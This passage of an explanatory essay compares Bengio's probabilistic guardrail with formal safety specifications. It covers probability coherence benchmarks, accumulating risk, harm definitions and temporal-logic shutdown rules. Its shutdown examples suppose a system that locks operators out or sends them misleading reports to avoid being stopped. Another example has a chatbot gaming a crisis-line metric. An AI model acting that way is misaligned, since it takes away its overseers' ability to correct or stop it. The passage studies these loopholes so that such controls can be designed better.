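It is sometimes possible to detect an unreliable estimate without knowing the right answer. By the law of total probability, the probability of an event $X$ must equal the average of its probabilities under each state $z$ of some hidden variable, weighted by how likely each state is:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current models obey this law. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be careful or careless. Given the track records in the prompt, the newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closure must then be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or about 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate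 call so that a model could not adjust its answer to fit earlier ones.

The table gives the average gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities. Gaps are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The hardest items involved several linked claims and described how reliable sources were only in words, such as "almost always correct".

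| Model | Average gap | Gap on the hardest items | Average error of direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The models were almost perfectly consistent on simpler problems that stated every number. A guardrail's questions will probably be more like the hardest items, since the evidence about chatbots and mental health is mostly in words. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. Part of the inconsistency persisted across wordings for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and, to a small extent, GPT-6.1 Sol, so averaging repeated answers would not remove that part.

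In every model, answers with larger gaps had larger errors. Answers with a gap above 0.5 were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with a gap of at most 0.1. Operators could therefore use the test to flag doubtful estimates, although a consistent answer can still be wrong.

None of these models had the training that Bengio and colleagues propose, which would penalize this kind of inconsistency. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's quick answers to be incoherent sometimes, and plan to improve those answers by averaging over hidden variables. In Potash's test, this average was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. The test also used only events with true probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas a guardrail against rare disasters would have to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in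 a hundred thousand.

### How small risks add up

The guardrail in the 2026 paper judges one answer at a time, by how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm. For an answer $q$ in context $c$, the increase is:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{release } q) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, \text{withhold})$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the log-odds of $p$, and a negative $\Delta$ counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if $\Delta$ is at least $\alpha$, a limit that the operators choose. (This is a different $\alpha$ from the one that decides which theories stay in the set.)

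With $\alpha = 1$, an answer may multiply the odds of harm by anything less than $e$, or about 2.7. Suppose each answer doubles the odds. This adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the log odds, so the guardrail releases each one. If the probability of harm starts at 0.1%, ten such answers multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the probability to about 51%.

The first release raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the tenth raises it from 34% to 51%. Both add 0.69 to the log-odds, so the guardrail treats them alike. Including past answers in the context doesn't fix this, because the earlier releases raise both sides of the comparison.

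A 1% cap on the probability of harm would have stopped the sequence at the fourth release, but it would block every answer whenever the risk was already above 1% for unrelated reasons. The comparison with withholding avoids that problem, but it assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Silence may also be dangerous if a user in crisis is waiting for a reply. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis.

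Bengio and colleagues set a second limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, on how much the whole series of answers may raise the log-odds of $H$ compared with never answering. In the example, the total increase is about 6.9. The guardrail's rule for single answers does not enforce this limit, so they have to assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within it. They say that someone must check or assume this for each harm event and deployment.

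If the increases added up over at most $N$ releases, operators could set $\alpha = A_{\text{safe}}/N$. With $A_{\text{safe}} = 1$ and ten releases, $\alpha$ would be 0.1, and each answer could raise the odds by about 10%. With a million releases, $\alpha$ would be 0.000001. The most consistent model in Potash's test had an average gap of 0.08, so operators could hardly enforce such a limit with estimates of that quality, even if some errors cancelled out in the comparison.

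The increases may not simply add up either. One reply might encourage a user to stop seeing friends and another to stop taking medication, and the two together could do far more harm than either alone. Bengio and colleagues mention running totals and limits that change over time as possible solutions, but leave them to future work.

### What the safety theorem covers

The main safety theorem in the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one that would push the total risk above $A_{\text{safe}}$ even with the guardrail in place:

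$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialized Predictors by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share.

They argue that the product is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm. In their chatbot example, the Predictor would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% probability and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

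Bengio and colleagues offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for errors of meaning, because a Predictor that misread "healthy" could make the same mistake with all 100 users. A single error might then have the same effect as thousands of independent ones. As with semantic coverage, the need for consistency offers little protection against an ordinary misreading like this one. Nobody can yet calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly, although finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small.

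The theorem doesn't cover uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse of an honest Predictor, adversarial queries, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It takes $H$ as given, so it doesn't protect against loopholes in the wording of $H$. Because it measures danger by the posterior, it also doesn't count hazards that the data fail to reveal. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he is working on similar guarantees for an agent built from the Predictor, but the 2026 paper does not provide them.

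## Comparison with formal safety specifications

Bengio's safety theorem takes the harm event as given, so the Predictor cannot fix a gap in the event's wording, however well it works. Engineers who certify aircraft controllers or medical devices try to avoid such gaps by writing their requirements in mathematics. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that would extend this practice to AI systems in general.

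### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of approaches to AI safety by three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that other people can check.

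For a self-driving car, the world model might describe how other vehicles can move, and the specification might require a gap of two metres. The verifier would try to prove that a planned route keeps this gap for every movement the model allows. The proof doesn't cover a lorry that moves in a way the model rules out.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the specification in their abstract as "a mathematical description of what effects are acceptable", but their definition is broader and allows a single specification, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimated bound that converges as computation increases. They include the estimated bound especially for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the behaviour to avoid.

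Bengio's approach is therefore a variant in the family. Its theories are the world model, $H$ is the specification, and the guardrail is the verifier. In practice it would be one of the weaker variants. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10, and they put level 6 at probabilistic inference that is sure to be accurate only after unlimited computation. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above, where developers know how much the verifier has left unchecked when it stops. The bounds in the Bayesian oracle paper would rank higher if anyone could compute the posterior exactly.

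### A scale of specifications

A second scale, from 0 to 7, ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At level 2, people write the specification in natural language and a black-box AI interprets it. At level 3, people write formulas by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. Level 4 puts neural networks inside a logical formula, so "harm" could be a symbol whose meaning a network has learned. At level 5, an AI writes the parts and people audit all of them. Level 6 is a hand-written formula for comprehensive safety, and level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

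Bengio's approach resembles level 2, although the Explainer's statements in ordinary language should make the interpreter less of a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulties of formal specification with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so a robust formula would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead forbid advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. "Harm" also has borderline cases on which people disagree.

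Developers often replace such a concept with something they can measure. For chatbot C, they might count how many users call a crisis line. That count could track harm fairly well until a system optimizes for it, perhaps by talking users out of calling (an example of Goodhart's law). Developers can also try to learn people's preferences from data, but even infinite data usually fit more than one set.

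Some specifications are much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI hardware with a remote kill switch.

### A formula for harm

Formal definitions of harm do exist. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action. Leaving out the context, the expected harm of an action $a$ is

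$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a] = \sum_{y,\,y^*} P(Y_a = y,\; Y_{\bar a} = y^*)\,\max\{0,\; U(y^*) - U(y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y$ is the person's outcome under $a$, $y^*$ is the outcome the same person would have had under $\bar a$, and $U$ measures wellbeing. The maximum with zero counts only people who end up worse off, so gains to others cannot cancel their losses.

Their example is a disease that kills half of patients if untreated; the other half recover. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. It therefore saves 60% of the half who would have died, and 80% of all patients survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so again 80% survive.

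Let $U$ be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. The formula then gives the share of patients who die but would have recovered without treatment. This share is zero for treatment 1 and 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% of all patients, for treatment 2. The survival rates are equal because treatment 2 also saves more of the patients who would have died without treatment (40% of all patients against 30%).

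The multiplication assumes that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered anyway. Survival rates alone cannot confirm this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The rates in this example are compatible with any probability of harm from 0% to 20%, so the estimate depends on the causal model.

This distinction matters for Bengio's guardrail too. If $H$ is "the patient dies", both treatments lower its probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and the guardrail would treat them alike. Operators who care about the difference would have to choose another event, such as "the treatment kills a patient who would have recovered without it". In the oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues do not choose between definitions of harm and require only that $H$ be either true or false.

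People still have to choose the default action and the measure of wellbeing. A doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient if the default is to treat, but a bystander with no duty of care causes no harm by doing nothing if that is the default. In the earlier example of a chatbot user who cuts off their family and reports being happier, the psychiatrists would now disagree about $U$.

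Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below this level and worse than an alternative. Their account can explain why leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one. They object that if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the formula from Richens and colleagues assigns no harm when a prescribed drug causes a rare and terrible reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that comparing the drug with no treatment shows the harm.

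They also offer a counterexample to the definition of Beckers and colleagues. Alice keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. They argue that Alice has harmed Bob under this definition.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use an invented example about tuberculosis to show a different problem. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than untreated, so comparing the options in pairs gives a circular ranking. This comparison counts how many people are worse off, whereas the formula above also accounts for how much worse off they are. Sawant and Stensrud would compare average wellbeing instead, which avoids circular rankings but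 cannot distinguish the two treatments that each leave 80% of patients alive.

### One rule in two forms

To apply the rule "The system must not reduce people's ability to shut it down" in Bengio's approach, operators could define $H$ with a sentence about a system S: "Before 1 January 2031, an action by S leaves its authorized operators less able to shut it down than if S had not acted." The Predictor would estimate the probability of this event for each proposed action.

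The formal version uses temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define a safety property as a formula of this kind, built from simple true-or-false facts about actions and states. With $\mathbf{G}$ for "always" and $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", a first attempt is

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{press} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{off})$$

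This means that whenever an operator presses the stop button, the system is eventually off. A system that shuts down ten years later would comply, so the operators add a limit of ten seconds. A system that locks the control room would still comply, because then nobody can press the button. The operators therefore also require that someone can always reach it:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{reach} \wedge (\text{press} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\text{off})\big)$$

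Now a fire in the corridor violates the specification even if S did nothing to cause it. The original rule compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, but a formula of this type describes only one course of events at a time.

S could also send the operators a misleading report that makes them unwilling to press the button. The formula permits this. The sentence forbids it only if misled operators count as "less able" to shut S down, and the Predictor would give some probability to each reading.

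| | Sentence with a probability | Temporal-logic formula |
|---|---|---|
| Who settles ambiguity | People settle part of it in the wording; the Predictor weighs the remaining readings | People settle it when they write the formula and define terms such as "reach" |
| What the method guarantees | At best a bound on the probability of harm, if the assumptions about theories and priors hold | Every course of events that the world model allows satisfies the formula |
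| What people can audit | The sentence, the records and the stated explanations, but not all of the network's reasoning | The formula, the world model and the proof |
| Where errors enter | Omissions in the sentence, misreadings and poor estimates | Omissions in the formula, bad definitions and a wrong world model |

The formula is probably the better choice for the button itself, since it involves few variables and a proof is realistic. It is much less suited to persuasion, because someone would first have to define "misleading" in terms a verifier can check.

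### Translating sentences into logic

Few operators can write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate ordinary sentences into it. The error rate can be high. Dantas and colleagues, who reviewed 38 studies, cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language had the right meaning.

Models do far better on requirements with a regular structure. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), they translated most requirements almost perfectly, but for one requirement they often reversed the if-then. This kind of mistake could make the shutdown rule useless, since a system that never turns off would satisfy "if the system is off, someone pressed the button". *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds that success falls as formulas get larger and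 their temporal operators are more deeply nested. The length of the original sentence has a less consistent effect.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that translated 64 safety requirements for dialysis into logic, then back into language, then into logic again. All 64 final formulas were equivalent to the first ones. This suggests the translation is stable, but a formula that misstates the original requirement could pass the same check.

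Conversely, some of the translations these studies count as errors may be reasonable readings. *LTLGuard* (2026) points out that one existing benchmark accepts only the meaning its expert intended. That standard is sensible for safety, but no translator can reliably meet it when the sentence is ambiguous.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, point out that existing translators give a formula for every instruction, even when the result is unreliable. Their system can decline to give one. It translates each formula back into English to compare it with the instruction, and translates the instruction several times to see whether the results agree. It combines these checks into a score and accepts the formula only if the score passes a threshold, which Wang and colleagues set using examples with known answers. If new instructions resemble those examples, the share of all instructions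 that lead to an accepted but wrong formula stays, on average, within a chosen limit.

If a translator got half of its formulas wrong and the limit were 5%, at most 55% of instructions could be accepted even with a perfect score, and about one in eleven of the accepted formulas could still be wrong.

### Keeping several translations

The operators don't have to settle on one formula. They could keep a probability distribution over several, as the definition of guaranteed safe AI allows:

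$$P(\text{violation} \mid a, D) = \sum_i P(\varphi_i \mid D)\, P(\varphi_i \text{ is false} \mid a, D)$$

where $\varphi_i$ is one formal translation of the rule. Suppose $\varphi_1$ requires only a prompt shutdown when someone presses the button, $\varphi_2$ also requires that someone can always reach it, and $\varphi_3$ also forbids misleading the operators. If their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the misleading report has a 90% chance of violating $\varphi_3$ but cannot violate the others, the probability of a violation is 0.09.

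A weighted list of candidate formulas combines some advantages of formal specifications and natural language. People can read each formula, unlike an interpretation hidden inside a neural network, and the list keeps uncertainty about the rule's meaning visible. But the list might not include the intended formula, and someone must still decide whether to average over the formulas or use a more cautious method. The weights are also hard to obtain. They could be set by counting how often a language model produces each translation, but those counts reflect the model's tendencies as much as the operators' intentions.

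*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) shows that such counts can be misleading. It studies security rules at Amazon Web Services, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One translation of this rule accepts any valid credential, a stricter one requires the client and server to show each other certificates, and a still stricter one also requires a signed token for payments. In 20 cases that experts judged, choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula 25% of the time.

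Acar and Goldweber's own method made no unsafe choices in the earlier cases. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, first orders the candidate rules from strict to lenient. The method starts with strict rules that guarantee what the sentence requires, and moves to a more lenient one only if a language model judges that the extra cases it allows also satisfy the sentence. If the model wrongly rejects a step, the rule is stricter than necessary, so only wrong acceptances are dangerous. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices in 152 further cases, and there may be more because they inspected only the cases that an AI judge had flagged.

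The method also produces a formula for the situations that the candidates leave undecided. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) similarly computes the sequences of events on which alternative translations disagree. For the shutdown rule, such a tool could find the misleading report and prompt the operators to say whether they meant to forbid it, which would be more informative than a weight of 0.1.

### Can a formula capture open-ended harm?

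The deepest objection is that a formula may not be able to capture harm at all. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and would replace it with more coherent concepts. If he is right, every formula for harm will have loopholes. A proof that a system meets its specification could make matters worse by giving operators confidence in the wrong specification, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

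Beckers and colleagues reply that many of the puzzles come from treating causation carelessly. In one of Bradley's cases, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. Simply comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise implies that the heart attack did him no harm, since he would have died anyway. A causal model can represent the heart attack as the actual cause of death, which restores the ordinary verdict that it harmed him. Where people still disagree, the model shows which assumption is in dispute.

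Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal statement of what the system should optimize, so the difficulty is not unique to their approach. They also expect better AI to help by proposing specifications, criticizing them and finding cases where two proposed specifications differ.

The first point is weaker against Bengio, because his guardrail can start from a sentence. But a sentence can also leave things out, as the operators' sentence left out users who were already ill. The work on security rules shows that the second point is already coming true for technical requirements. Harm to mental health is a much harder test, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

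### The Safeguarded AI programme

The British research agency ARIA is funding part of this agenda through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's page on it. Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. It originally aimed to show that AI could work in critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

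The programme's plans have since changed considerably. ARIA cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialized machine learning because Dalrymple expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. Eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure.

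The thesis proposes writing specifications as probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries. Its example is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which is close to the comparison in Bengio's guardrail between releasing an answer and withholding it. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over more of the proof work. The programme therefore also funds tools that help people state what they want and find hidden assumptions, and research on how to combine the preferences of the people a specification affects. Its current cybersecurity projects do not require a general formula for harm to people. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
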